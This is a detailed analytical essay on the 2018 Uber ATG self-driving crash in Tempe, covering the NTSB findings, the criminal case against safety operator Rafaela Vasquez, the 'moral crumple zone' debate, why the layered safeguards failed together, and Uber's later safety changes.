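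By then, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family. 12News reported that the settlement came less than two weeks after the crash, and Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, said it took ten days. At that point the preliminary report was still almost two months away, and the public knew very little about what the software had done.

The lawyers Kratter and Morrison infer from Uber's wealth and the speed of the settlement that the company wanted to avoid discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant documents. They may be right, but this is not much evidence of motive, and a company whose car has just killed someone has other reasons to settle quickly, including sympathy and bad publicity. Herzberg's husband and daughter also sued the city of Tempe, according to Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*.

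The Maricopa County Attorney's Office was responsible for the criminal case, but it had a conflict of interest because it had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. On 4 March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk wrote back that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". This removed the conflict, and she returned the case to Maricopa County to consider other charges.

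Polk's letter is short and gives no reasons. It does not name the offences she considered, and it refers only to the corporation, not to its managers or engineers. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor whom Wamsley interviewed, said the letter did not exonerate Uber. Polk had decided only that she had no criminal case against the company.

She also thought the evidence about the operator was incomplete. Nine months after the police had called the crash entirely avoidable, she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", and when, given the car's speed and the lighting. Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019) noted that Vasquez could still face a vehicular manslaughter charge.

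### The NTSB's "probable cause"

The NTSB's board met on 19 November 2019 and adopted a statement of causes in three parts:

- **Probable cause.** Vasquez did not keep watch on the road or on the ADS, because she was looking at her own phone, a distraction that the board said lasted "throughout the trip".
- **Contributing causes.** Uber ATG's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate, its oversight of operators was ineffective, and it lacked adequate ways to deal with their automation complacency. The board called all of this "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture".
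- **Further factors.** Herzberg, who was impaired, crossed outside a crosswalk, and the Arizona Department of Transportation did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently.

The NTSB criticised the software's wrong predictions, the suppressed braking and Volvo's disabled systems in its 19 separate findings, but its statement of causes covers them only indirectly, by citing Uber ATG's poor risk assessment. Someone who read only that statement would not learn that the car had detected Herzberg and failed to brake.

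A probable cause in an NTSB report is the agency's explanation of why an accident happened, which it uses to recommend ways to prevent another. It does not assign fault. Federal regulations describe NTSB investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties", and Congress has barred the use of the agency's accident reports in civil suits for damages.

"Probable cause" has a different meaning in criminal law, where it refers to enough evidence to justify charging someone. The board's conclusion about Vasquez therefore did not establish that prosecutors had grounds to charge her, as her lawyers pointed out.

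Those lawyers also overstated the report in their client's favor. They argued that her conduct "barely cracked" the NTSB's top ten concerns, because it comes ninth and tenth in the list of findings. But the list is not ranked by importance, since its first item rules out causes such as fatigue and its second commends the emergency response. They also wrote that the agency had blamed any inattention directly on Uber's negligence. The NTSB made the weaker finding that Uber ATG's safety culture "created conditions" that contributed to her distraction.

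News outlets emphasised different parts of the statement. METRO Magazine's headline was *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019), while later court reports called Vasquez's failure to monitor the road the main cause. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, gave some support to METRO's emphasis when he opened the meeting, describing the actions of both the ADS and the operator as "symptoms of a deeper problem", the company's ineffective safety culture (TTNews, 2019).

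The probable cause statement makes more sense if it lists the failures by how close they were to the crash, from Vasquez to the company and then the state, rather than by how much blame each party deserved. Ordering them by blame would seem odd if her inattention was a symptom of the company's safety culture, because the statement calls her inattention the probable cause and the culture only a contributing one.

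### Where board members put the emphasis

NTSB members adopted the findings, probable cause and recommendations without amendment, as the law firm Eckert Seamans noted in *NTSB Shares Investigation Findings and Recommendations Regarding March 2018 Uber ATG Fatality* (2019). The NTSB's report contains no dissent, but vice chairman Bruce Landsberg added a concurring statement six days after the adoption. He agreed with the conclusion but spread the responsibility more widely.

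Landsberg objected to the word "accident" because he thought everything about the crash was predictable except the exact time and place. He criticised Vasquez for using her phone and Uber ATG for installing cameras that nobody monitored. He also criticised Herzberg. He acknowledged that some readers might call this victim-blaming, but believed people bear some responsibility for their own safety.

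To show that Herzberg's death was predictable, he cited an NTSB study of pedestrian deaths in which nearly 75% happened in the dark and over 70% between intersections. Those figures are arguably stronger evidence against Uber ATG than against Herzberg, because a company testing cars at night on a 45 mph road should have expected people to cross away from crosswalks.

Landsberg and another member, Jennifer Homendy, also criticized the federal government more than the formal statement of causes did. That statement names Arizona's transportation department but leaves out NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator. Homendy read NHTSA's mission statement aloud at the meeting. Landsberg wrote that the agency should "put safety first and technology advancement second". TTNews reported that at the meeting he doubted that federal and state agencies were ensuring safe testing and objected to leaving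 it "all up to the manufacturers and the marketing departments".

### The charge against Vasquez

A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide on 27 August 2020. Prosecutors announced the indictment on Tuesday 15 September, so some accounts give that as the date of the charge. She pleaded not guilty that day, according to 12News and an Associated Press report on CKOM, though ABC15 dates the plea to Monday 14 September. The court released her with an ankle monitor.

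County attorney Allister Adel presented the case as one of distracted driving. She said in a statement that anyone who gets behind the wheel has "a responsibility to control and operate that vehicle safely". To convict Vasquez, prosecutors would have had to show that her conduct was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

Kratter and Morrison argued that the grand jury had misunderstood "the same situation" because prosecutors let jurors compare Vasquez with the driver of an ordinary car rather than with someone monitoring an automated one. Research on complacency gives this argument some support, since people are much worse at watching a machine drive than at driving. But the comparison they wanted might not have helped her. Other operators in Tempe had the same training and rules, and a jury could reasonably have expected more vigilance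 from someone paid to watch the road.

Vasquez's lawyers asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury for a new decision. Phoenix New Times, reporting on their motion, accepted that Vasquez should have seen Herzberg sooner but said there was "far more to the story". The lawyers said the grand jurors never heard that an Uber whistleblower had warned a detective about the company's safety practices and told him not to trust Uber to be forthcoming. They also said prosecutors had withheld critical NTSB findings, and that the grand jury had indicted her by the slimmest of margins.

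They accused Tempe police of handing much of the investigation to Uber, which had an interest in blaming someone else. They added that the city and state had the same interest in avoiding liability. The NTSB also depended on Uber ATG for data about the software, but its conclusions were much harsher on the company.

The motion criticized Uber and Arizona as much as it defended Vasquez. It quotes a line that it attributes to an email Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, sent the day after the crash: "We can afford to make mistakes. We can't afford to slow down." It is hard to know what he meant without the rest of the email. The motion also quotes Governor Doug Ducey, who welcomed Uber's cars in December 2016 after California had threatened legal action over the company's testing there without a permit: "California may not want you, but we do."

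Some of the motion's claims are wrong or doubtful, including the claim that Herzberg's bicycle had no headlight. The NTSB found a small one that was lit. The more important dispute was over what Vasquez had been looking at.

### Two phones

Vasquez had a work phone and a personal phone in the car. In *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the prosecutors, Kratter and Morrison (2022) argued that the police had confused the two phones. Their account also differs from what Vasquez told the NTSB.

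| Account | Personal phone | Work phone | What she was looking at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez to NTSB investigators | In her purse | On the passenger seat | The dashboard tablet |
| Her lawyers in 2022 | On the passenger seat, playing the show's sound through the car | Near her right knee | Work messages |
| Police testimony to the grand jury | Near her right knee, showing *The Voice* | Not specified | The show |

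The lawyers said that police had extracted the data from both phones and could have settled the question by examining them. Only the personal phone had the Hulu app. Its case was metallic gold and the work phone's was black, so the video from inside the car should show which phone was by her knee. They also wrote that Uber required operators to keep up with a constant stream of messages from headquarters on Slack, a workplace chat service, and encouraged them to listen to podcasts, audiobooks or shows to stay alert.

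The detective who testified to the grand jury had counted at least 166 times that the safety operator looked towards her right knee, and said that the operator sometimes smiled or laughed while looking there. She could have been watching a talent show, but she could also have been reading a funny message or listening to a show while glancing down.

According to the letter, the prosecutors replied in writing that Vasquez could present her "alternative account" at trial and that they did not have to give a grand jury every theory that might clear her. This procedural argument did not settle which phone was which. The letter also compared their conduct with that of another prosecutor in the same office, who had been notified a week earlier that the office intended to dismiss her, citing excessive charging and failure to review evidence. The comparison did not persuade the office to drop the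 case.

The lawyers' account is more credible because it is specific enough to check, and it is consistent with the Hulu records, which show only that the programme was playing. But Vasquez first told investigators that she had used neither phone before the crash, and the alleged duty to read messages seems to conflict with Uber ATG's ban on using phones at the wheel.

Even if the lawyers were right, Vasquez was looking down for most of the last six seconds. But she would have been reading messages because her employer told her to, which would put her in a very different position from an operator watching television. The NTSB's statement of probable cause would also be wrong to specify her *personal* phone.

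### The guilty plea

On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment before trial, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office announced the result the same day, according to MLex's *Driver in Uber autonomous vehicle pleads guilty in Arizona crash* (2023).

Under Arizona law, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. Recklessness involves consciously disregarding a risk, while criminal negligence involves failing to perceive one. Vasquez therefore formally admitted to a more culpable state of mind than the original charge required, but not to causing Herzberg's death. Lawyers often choose the offence in a plea agreement for the sentence it allows, so her plea is weak evidence of what she was thinking.

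She avoided a possible prison term. Wired gave a range of four to eight years for negligent homicide, while Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* gave a minimum of one year. The accounts may differ because Arizona's sentencing ranges depend partly on how prosecutors classify an offence.

LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* gives the most detailed account of the hearing. Albert Morrison, one of Vasquez's lawyers, asked for six months of unsupervised probation and told the judge that Uber should share the blame. He argued that once the company sent her out alone, a crash was only a matter of time. Prosecutor Tiffany Brady replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

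Brady's phrase leaves out the logging and tagging that Uber ATG had added to the operator's work in autumn 2017. The omission matters little here, because the tablet had needed no response from Vasquez in the minutes before the crash. Morrison's claim that a crash was bound to happen goes further than the evidence. Using a single operator made a fatal crash more likely, but cars had been driving in Tempe that way for about five months without killing anyone.

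County attorney Rachel Mitchell, who had succeeded Adel, called the sentence appropriate given the "mitigating and aggravating factors". Vasquez pleaded guilty to an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanor if she completed probation. A full three-year probation term would have ended in July 2026. Press coverage largely stopped after the sentencing, and it is unclear whether the court reclassified the conviction.

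There was no trial, so no jury compared the phones in the video or decided what care a reasonable person would take while supervising a self-driving car. Uber's managers also did not have to defend their decisions to a jury.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits what Vasquez's defenders think happened to her. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of a complex automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. An operator in a moral crumple zone takes the blame when the system fails, despite having limited control over it, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which operators had to deal with confusing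 information from automated systems and then took much of the blame.

Much of the Tempe case fits this description. People other than Vasquez at Uber ATG wrote the prediction software, decided that it should suppress emergency braking, switched off Volvo's system and removed the second operator. The NTSB criticised each of these decisions, yet Vasquez is the only person whom prosecutors charged over Herzberg's death. Uber settled with the family, and Polk used a single sentence to clear the company of criminal liability.

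The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had a few seconds to respond, and Vasquez had so little time only because she looked up so late. This bears on the question, raised in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, of whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly when a self-driving car fails.

The main reply to the crumple-zone argument is that Vasquez had a great deal of control. The brakes and steering would have responded to her at any moment. She had trained for this kind of emergency, knew that the car made mistakes, and knew that the company banned phone use. Elish's examples involve operators struggling to understand a failing system, whereas Vasquez needed only to see a person in the road and brake. According to the prosecution, she was watching television while Uber was paying her to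 monitor the road, and the software's design did not make her do that.

Elish's argument is more persuasive when applied to attention. Vasquez could take control of the car whenever she chose, but people have much less control over how well they keep watching for hours when almost nothing happens. Uber ATG designed a job that people predictably do badly and then rarely checked whether they were doing it. In his critique on Visual Expert, Green accuses the NTSB of contradicting itself by emphasising how poorly people supervise automated cars and then agreeing with the police that Vasquez had caused the crash.

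A mistake can be common, even predictable, and still be the immediate cause of a crash. But if Vasquez's distraction was typical, as the NTSB believed, replacing her with another operator might not have made the car much safer.

How far this excuses her depends heavily on what she was using the phones for. People have little control over gradually losing concentration on an empty road, but they choose to put on a television programme and look at it repeatedly, even if boredom and misplaced trust make that more tempting. If she was instead reading messages that Uber required her to read, the company had created the distraction, and the crumple-zone argument is much stronger.

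Vasquez and Uber can each be fully responsible for their own part in the same death. The NTSB's statement of causes allows for both being responsible, but the criminal case did not hold both responsible. Prosecutors could show a jury video of Vasquez looking down. To convict Uber, they would have needed to tie the death to decisions that different people had made over many months, some of them for defensible engineering reasons.

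## Why the safeguards failed together

Safety engineers usually start with how the parts of a system affected one another, which for the Tempe crash means asking how each safeguard depended on the others. A prosecutor, by contrast, has to find someone whose conduct caused a death.

### What each safeguard relied on

Uber ATG explained some of its assumptions about the other layers to investigators, but the evidence for the rest is indirect. For each safeguard the company had removed, the second column gives what the removal relied on.

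| Safeguard | What it relied on | Evidence of that reliance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ADS's emergency response | The operator, to handle any emergency beyond the software's limits | Documented in the design | The software withheld hard braking, and the operator steered 0.02 s before impact |
| Volvo's warning and braking (off) | The ADS and the operator, to do the same job | Inferred; the recorded reason is incompatibility | Neither braked before impact |
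| Safety operator | Her own attention | Documented in the procedures | She looked down until about 1 s before impact |
| Safety operator | The software, to drive safely while she looked away | Inferred from research on complacency | The software never predicted the crossing |
| Second operator (removed) | The remaining operator and the tablet, to cover both jobs | Documented in Uber ATG's explanation | Nobody else was watching the road |
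| Supervision | Colleagues, to report rule-breaking | Documented in Uber ATG's account of its video checks | Nobody reported her, and there is no sign that anyone checked her video |
| Outside review | The person in the car | Inferred; Arizona's extra conditions covered only cars without one | Arizona reviewed nothing |

The strongest case is the suppressed braking. The NTSB says that this design assumed an attentive operator who would recognise the hazard in time.

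The case is much weaker for Volvo's braking, because there is no published record of anyone at Uber ATG judging that the remaining safeguards were good enough without it. Someone may have made that judgement and never written it down. It is at least as plausible that nobody considered whether the other safeguards were enough, since assessing risk was nobody's only job. That would be a different failing from misjudging them.

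The safeguards in the table mostly relied on the operator in the end, so the claim that each was counted on to cover for the others overstates how mutual the reliance was. If she also trusted the software to keep the car safe while she looked away, the reliance was circular, because the software left the worst emergencies to her.

### How one failure makes another more likely

Multiplying two failure rates gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. The general rule is:

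P(both fail) = P(ADS fails) × P(operator fails, given that the ADS fails)

The last term is the operator's failure rate when the software has already failed. It can be much higher than her overall failure rate, and several features of Uber's test programme raised it.

One was complacency. Take again the car whose dangerous mistakes go uncaught once every 10,000 miles, because it makes one every 1,000 miles and its operator misses one in ten. Suppose engineers improve the software until it makes such a mistake only every 5,000 miles. The operator sees fewer mistakes, relaxes, and now misses half of them:

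1/5,000 × 1/2 = 1/10,000

If self-driving software made a fifth as many errors but its operators became five times as likely to miss each one, pedestrians would be no safer. This example is hypothetical, and no published study measures how Uber's operators changed as the cars improved. But a developer can't assume that better software makes a supervised test safer by the same factor.

Uber's car neither braked nor sounded an alert for one second after detecting an emergency, which also made the safeguards more likely to fail together. A chime or sudden braking can draw a distracted operator's eyes back to the road and give her some chance of recovering from her lapse.

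The silence could also mislead an attentive operator. Someone who saw Herzberg early, and knew not to intervene until a collision was imminent, might have waited to see whether the car would respond. The car was slowing slightly over the last 2.5 seconds for its planned right turn, and an operator could have mistaken this for a reaction to the pedestrian. Nothing suggests that Rafaela Vasquez made this mistake, since she was looking down for most of that time.

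The software was slow to recognise that someone was crossing the road, which also made the operator more likely to fail because it left less time to react. An operator might reliably correct a car that drifts slowly out of its lane but still fail when the car doesn't brake for someone 20 metres ahead.

Darkness explains less of the safeguards' shared failure than one might expect. Cameras and human eyes depend on visible light, but lidar and radar do not, and both detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact. The software failed to work out where she was going, and the operator was looking at the bottom of the console. Better street lighting would probably not have changed either of these.

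### What one operator's glances suggest

An operator who misses, for example, one dangerous mistake in ten cuts the risk tenfold. The measurements of Vasquez's gaze do not support assuming that she was that reliable.

The NTSB found that she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Suppose that the software's dangerous mistakes arrive at random moments, and that she catches every mistake that arrives while she is looking up and misses the rest. She then misses 34% of them, and her presence reduces the risk by a factor of:

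1 ÷ 0.34 = 2.9

The Tempe police measured her glances separately. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, a 2019 study by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues of ways to investigate road crashes, reports that the police counted 204 glances over 11.8 miles, with her eyes off the road for 6 minutes 47 seconds. The study puts this at over 25% of the time, which would make the reduction a little less than fourfold.

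Both results are based on the assumption that anyone looking at the road notices what is on it. Someone who has just looked up from a phone needs a moment to take in the scene, so the true reduction may be smaller.

Another assumption works the other way. The police totals come to an average of two seconds a glance, and many hazards last longer than that. Suppose a hazard develops slowly enough that she could still deal with it if she looked up within three seconds. Only a glance of more than three seconds could then make her miss it. In nearly three minutes before the crash, she made seven glances of at least three seconds, none longer than 6.9. The moments at which such a hazard could begin and be missed therefore add up to at most:

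7 × (6.9 − 3) = 27 seconds

That is about a sixth of the period, so with the same habits she would have caught at least five out of six such hazards, again assuming that looking up was enough. How much she can help depends heavily on how much time she has to react. Software that detects danger three seconds earlier, or at least behaves oddly enough to attract attention, makes its supervisor more effective even if her behaviour stays the same.

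The threefold figure comes from one operator on one trip, which was scrutinized only because it ended in a death. Trips that end in crashes probably involve more distraction than most, so the figure should not be applied to all 254 of Uber's operators in Tempe. Uber's cameras were already filming operators before the crash, so the company could have made the same measurement across a sample of ordinary shifts.

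### Four conditions for counting a backup

An engineer who wants to credit a safeguard with reducing risk can start by asking whether it meets four conditions:

- It detects the hazard by different means from the system it backs up.
- It has the authority to act.
- It has enough time to act.
- Someone notices when it stops working.

None of the arrangements in Tempe met all four when it mattered.

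| Safeguard | Different means of detection | Authority | Time | Failure noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ADS's emergency response | No, it used the same labels and predictions | Limited to 7 m/s², and not merely to soften an impact | 1.2 s, less 1 s of suppression | No alert until 0.2 s before impact |
| Volvo's warning and braking | Yes, its own radar and camera | None while the ADS was driving | Enough in most of Volvo's simulations | Uber ATG knew it was off |
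| Safety operator | Yes, her own eyes | Full | About 2 to 4 s if watching | No, nobody was monitoring her |
| Second operator | Yes | Could warn the driver | Tight, because a warning takes time | The driver might have noticed |
| Supervisors | Yes, video of the operator | Could retrain or dismiss | Weeks or months before the crash | No, they kept no record of clean checks |
| State review | None took place | Could suspend testing | Months before the crash | Only after the crash |

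Relying on the operator may have looked reasonable on paper because she could spot hazards without depending on the software's unreliable labels, and her brake pedal overrode everything else. But attention can fail without leaving any sign, unlike a sensor that stops sending data. The car had a camera pointed at her face, but nothing in the car or at the depot would react if she looked away, as she did for 26.5 seconds on her first lap.

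Supervision had a similar weakness. Uber ATG did not record checks that found no problems, so a month with no checks would have left the same records as a month of perfect behaviour by operators.

Volvo's braking was unusual among the safeguards because its absence was known. Knowing that a safeguard is missing helps only if someone then adds another or restricts the tests, for example by lowering the speed limit.

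The 2023 Cruise robotaxi crash shows how a fallback can fail under the same conditions as the system it backs up. After the collision, the car began a manoeuvre meant to bring it to a safer stop. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, recounts that several sensors indicated a pedestrian under the vehicle, but the car failed to recognise the situation and dragged her. The fallback depended on the car's flawed understanding of the scene. The car also moved off almost at once, so the remote staff who might have stopped it had no time to assess what had happened.

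### Putting a simple checker beside a complex driver

An established way to make a backup independent is to pair the complex driving software with a much simpler checker. The driving software, which usually includes models trained on large amounts of data, decides where the car should go. The checker runs separately and tests a narrow condition, such as whether the car can still stop before the nearest solid object in its lane. If the car can't, or soon won't be able to, the checker applies the brakes.

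A short rule is attractive as a checker because engineers can test it thoroughly, whereas they cannot test a learned model on every possible street scene. If the checker reliably catches one kind of hazard, it limits the risk from that hazard however badly the model misjudges it.

The Tempe log allows a rough calculation of what such a rule might have done. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS placed Herzberg partly in the car's lane. The car was travelling at 43.8 mph (19.6 metres per second), and the logged speeds put it about 28 metres from the point of impact. With braking at 9 m/s² and a 0.2-second delay, the distance needed to stop is:

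19.6 × 0.2 + 19.6² ÷ (2 × 9) = 25.3 metres

A rule to brake for any solid object in the lane would have stopped the car nearly 3 metres short of the pedestrian. The rule doesn't require a label, tracking history or predicted path for the object. The real software had detected something solid in the lane and planned to steer around her.

A small delay could change this result, however. At that speed the car covers the spare distance in about 0.14 seconds. Log entries can be a tenth of a second apart, so a checker working at that rate could have waited for one more reading, but not two, to rule out a sensor error. A checker with its own sensors might also have detected her in the lane slightly later.

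A rule this blunt would also brake for a parked car that sticks out slightly or a cyclist riding on the lane marking. Adding a second system that can brake by itself multiplies the missed hazards together, if the two are independent, but it adds up the needless stops. Suppose each system misses one hazard in ten and brakes needlessly once every 1,000 miles:

| Arrangement | Hazards missed | Needless stops |
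|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 10% | 1 per 1,000 miles |
| Either system can brake | 1% | Up to 2 per 1,000 miles |
| Both must agree | 19% | Far fewer than 1 per 1,000 miles |

Uber ATG's method of preventing needless hard stops was stricter than any of these, because only the operator could brake hard if an emergency did not ease.

Volvo's factory braking was the nearest thing to a checker already in the car. It was simpler than the ADS, another company had designed it, and it had its own sensors. But leaving it switched on would not have been enough. It would have needed:

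- radar that did not interfere with Uber's;
- the final say over the brakes in an emergency;
- a speed range that covered the tests, since its pedestrian function worked up to 43 mph and Uber ATG tested at up to 45;
- a way to tell the operator when it was unavailable;
- an acceptable rate of needless braking with the ADS at the wheel.

Volvo designed its emergency braking system for cars with human drivers, who usually slow down well before it has to intervene. A prototype that passes closer to obstacles or brakes later than human drivers do could trigger the system more often, even if the system works as intended. Uber ATG would have had to measure how often its prototype did so.

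Uber ATG and Volvo later settled which system would take priority, which the NTSB says depends on the circumstances. This arrangement is looser than a pure checker design, in which the checker can always override the driving software. It may still be sensible, because two systems can disagree about whether to brake or steer.

*CoSafe* (2026) suggests how much a checking layer can help. It puts one around several learned driving systems and tests them on InterDrive, a simulated benchmark. The layer cut safety violations by 87.8%. It also raised the share of each route that the cars completed by an average of 16%, so the safety gains did not come merely from stopping the cars. The largest gains came on the kind of traffic interaction where two of the unprotected systems had done worst, which is encouraging for anyone testing an immature prototype. But a benchmark built around difficult interactions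 is a poor guide to needless braking, which matters mostly over months of uneventful driving.

As with a human supervisor, it is hard to estimate how well a safety monitor and the driving policy (the part that decides how to respond to hazards) work together, because their failures may not be independent. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), a mathematical model of accidents, avoids multiplying two separate failure rates by using a single rate for the pair, but someone still has to estimate that rate.

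In that model, tiny failure rates in the response to correctly detected hazards led to many more accidents than much larger probabilities of failing to perceive a hazard. The study acknowledges that the two kinds of number are not directly comparable, but the result is a reason not to judge a car mainly by how well it detects hazards.

### Slowing down when the software is unsure

A checker of this kind acts late and hard, whereas some authors would rather have the car act earlier and more gently. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on how automated vehicles should trade speed against accuracy, argues from the Tempe crash that a car should recognise when its own sensing is unreliable and slow down to gain time. The paper assumes there were no other cars on the road, in which case slowing would probably have been safe. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, also cites the crash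 as a reason for a cautious fallback when the software encounters something unlike its training data.

The log contains an obvious sign of uncertainty. From 3.8 seconds before impact, the software's label for Herzberg switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other". The car was about 72 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. If it had then slowed at a steady 2 m/s², much as a driver does for a red light, it would have taken 4.7 seconds to reach the point of impact instead of 3.8:

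20 × 4.7 − ½ × 2 × 4.7² = 72 metres

Herzberg was walking at 1.7 metres per second, so she would have gone about 1.5 metres farther in the extra 0.9 seconds. The police calculated that she needed 64 centimetres to clear the car. Even if she had stopped in its path, the car would have hit her at about 24 mph instead of 39. If the car had slowed at only 1 m/s², she would have gained just 0.2 seconds, which was not enough to clear it.

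Gentle braking would therefore probably have prevented the collision even if the software had never identified her as a pedestrian. An unexpected slowdown on an open road would also have given the operator a reason to look up.

False alarms are again the problem. Self-driving software often changes how it labels an object, so a car that slowed at every change might drive very slowly through Tempe and annoy the drivers behind it. The rule would need to be narrower, perhaps slowing the car only for an uncertain object that is on the road and close to the car's lane. Still, developers can tolerate more needless slowdowns than needless emergency stops, because slowing gently does much less harm.

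### Why analysts propose different remedies

In the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, the best-known picture of layered safety, each layer of protection is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Stanton and colleagues analysed the Tempe crash using a method built on this model, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). It sorts failures into unsafe acts, the conditions that encouraged them, supervision, and the organisation. At the top level, the organisation, they placed Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour in its test programme.

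Vasquez's alleged television watching has been classed as a "routine" violation, which in HFACS normally means a habitual one that the organisation tolerates. It may have been habitual and tolerated, but Uber ATG's records are too thin to establish how common phone use was.

In Tempe, some of the weaknesses in the safeguards came from lasting decisions by the company, and one weakness could make another worse. Reason's Swiss cheese model can account for this by tracing the holes to management. But its picture of separate slices makes the connections easy to miss, and can suggest that unrelated weaknesses happened to line up for a few seconds. The natural remedy is to add safeguards and repair the weak ones, for example by restoring the second operator.

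A fault tree, another method in the same study, has a similar limitation. It joins the immediate causes of the crash with "and" because the collision needed all three: Herzberg crossing, automatic braking not activating, and the operator intervening too late. But the authors list complacency about the automation as a cause of the operator's failure, so that branch depends partly on how the software usually behaved. Multiplying the probabilities of the branches would therefore underestimate the risk.

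The engineer Nancy Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a problem of control rather than component reliability (*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, 2023). Controllers give commands, actuators carry them out, and sensors report the results. An accident can happen even if every component does what its designers specified. The suppressed braking is a good example, because the software followed its rules exactly.

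The ADS and the operator both controlled the Tempe car's brakes, but the ADS had no information on whether she was looking at the road, and she had no way of knowing that it was withholding braking. Sumwalt told the Senate that in a test vehicle it might not be immediately apparent who is in control or whether the computer and the person share control. The remedy is therefore to improve the exchange of information by monitoring the operator's gaze and sounding an alert as soon as the software detects an emergency. A second operator would help mainly by adding another source of feedback.

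Working from the NTSB's preliminary report and press coverage, Stanton and colleagues also applied the version of STAMP designed for investigating accidents, and concluded that the failures mainly concerned control rather than feedback. That conclusion is hard to accept now because the NTSB's final report later described two failures of feedback. The system suppressed braking for a second without alerting the operator, and supervisors rarely watched the video of operators.

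Their study contains other mistakes for the same reason. It describes the road as unlit, although the street lights were on, and it says Uber switched off Volvo's braking system to avoid an erratic ride. The second mistake affects the remedy. If comfort had been the reason, Uber could easily have followed the study's advice to leave the system on. But the radars and brake commands of Volvo's and Uber's systems conflicted, so engineers had to make the two compatible first.

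The study recommends AcciMap overall, a method that charts decisions from the car up to government and international bodies. For Tempe, it links 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events, and produces 21 possible recommendations, including new testing standards, permits, dual controls and a fence along the median. This breadth makes it easier to avoid blaming one person, but the study does not estimate which changes would prevent the most harm.

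The paper acknowledges that AcciMap also cannot show how an organisation drifts from safe to unsafe practice over time. The gap is significant here because Uber ATG went from two operators to one and then tested that way for about five months.

The safety case that Koopman set out with Beth Osyk applies before a crash. Uber ATG could hardly have shown that its operators stayed alert without systematically checking its video. Its emergency design also conflicts with the requirement that a person can realistically catch the car's failures, because the software left the operator alone to handle the hazards that allowed the least time. Reason's model and STAMP can both lead to sensible additions to the car. Koopman and Osyk would also require evidence that the additions work, and a company without that evidence should not be testing on public roads.

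The difference between independent and linked failures is clearest for the second operator. Stanton and colleagues recommend two people who swap tasks regularly, with one always watching the road. If each operator looked down 34% of the time, independently of the other, both would be looking down about 12% of the time (0.34²), and the risk would fall roughly eightfold, compared with threefold for one operator. But two people on the same dull route can become complacent together or distract each other in conversation. They can also keep each other attentive, in which case both would be looking down less than 12% of the time. Uber ATG had two-person crews and cameras in its cars for much of 2017, so it could have checked how crews behaved before it removed the second person.

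## What test practice, standards and regulation changed after 2018

Uber ATG stopped all its automated tests on public roads the day after the crash. A week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. In May 2018 the company closed its Arizona programme and let almost 300 workers go, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*. It resumed automated testing on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. (Transport Topics dates the return to July. Uber did put cars back on Pittsburgh's streets that month, but people were driving them by hand.)

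### What Uber changed before it tested again

During the nine-month break in testing, Uber ATG reviewed its own safety practices and paid for an outside review. The NTSB lists the changes the company had made by the time testing resumed, and most of them correspond to a particular gap in the Tempe safeguards.

| March 2018 | From December 2018 |
|---|---|
| Volvo's warning and braking off while the ADS drove | Both on; Uber's radars on a different frequency, and an agreed order of priority for braking commands |
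| One second of action suppression | No suppression |
| No hard braking merely to soften an impact | Hard braking even if a collision is unavoidable |
| Jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | Jerk limit of 20 m/s³ |
| Tracking history lost when a label changed | Tracking history kept |
| No goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk | Crossing midblock is a possible goal |
| One operator, who also tagged events | Two operators; the one in the passenger seat tags events and keeps a second watch |
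| Supervisors rarely looked at video | A camera system sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and alerts a supervisor |
| Up to 10 hours of driving per shift | Up to 4 hours, with a compulsory break after 2 |
| Head of operations also managed safety | Separate safety department; any employee can ask for testing to stop |
| Up to 45 mph | Up to 25 mph |

Uber ATG removed suppression gradually, first cutting the delay to less than a second, then dropping it altogether after checking the effect. It also gave new operators at least 30 hours of instruction before they drove, including practice in talking to each other during a test, and required each operator to sign the phone policy.

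In Tempe, the car detected an emergency but did not warn the operator for a second. Uber's software changes did not obviously fix this problem, but turning on Volvo's collision warning did. The operator could then get a warning from equipment that did not depend on Uber's labels or predictions.

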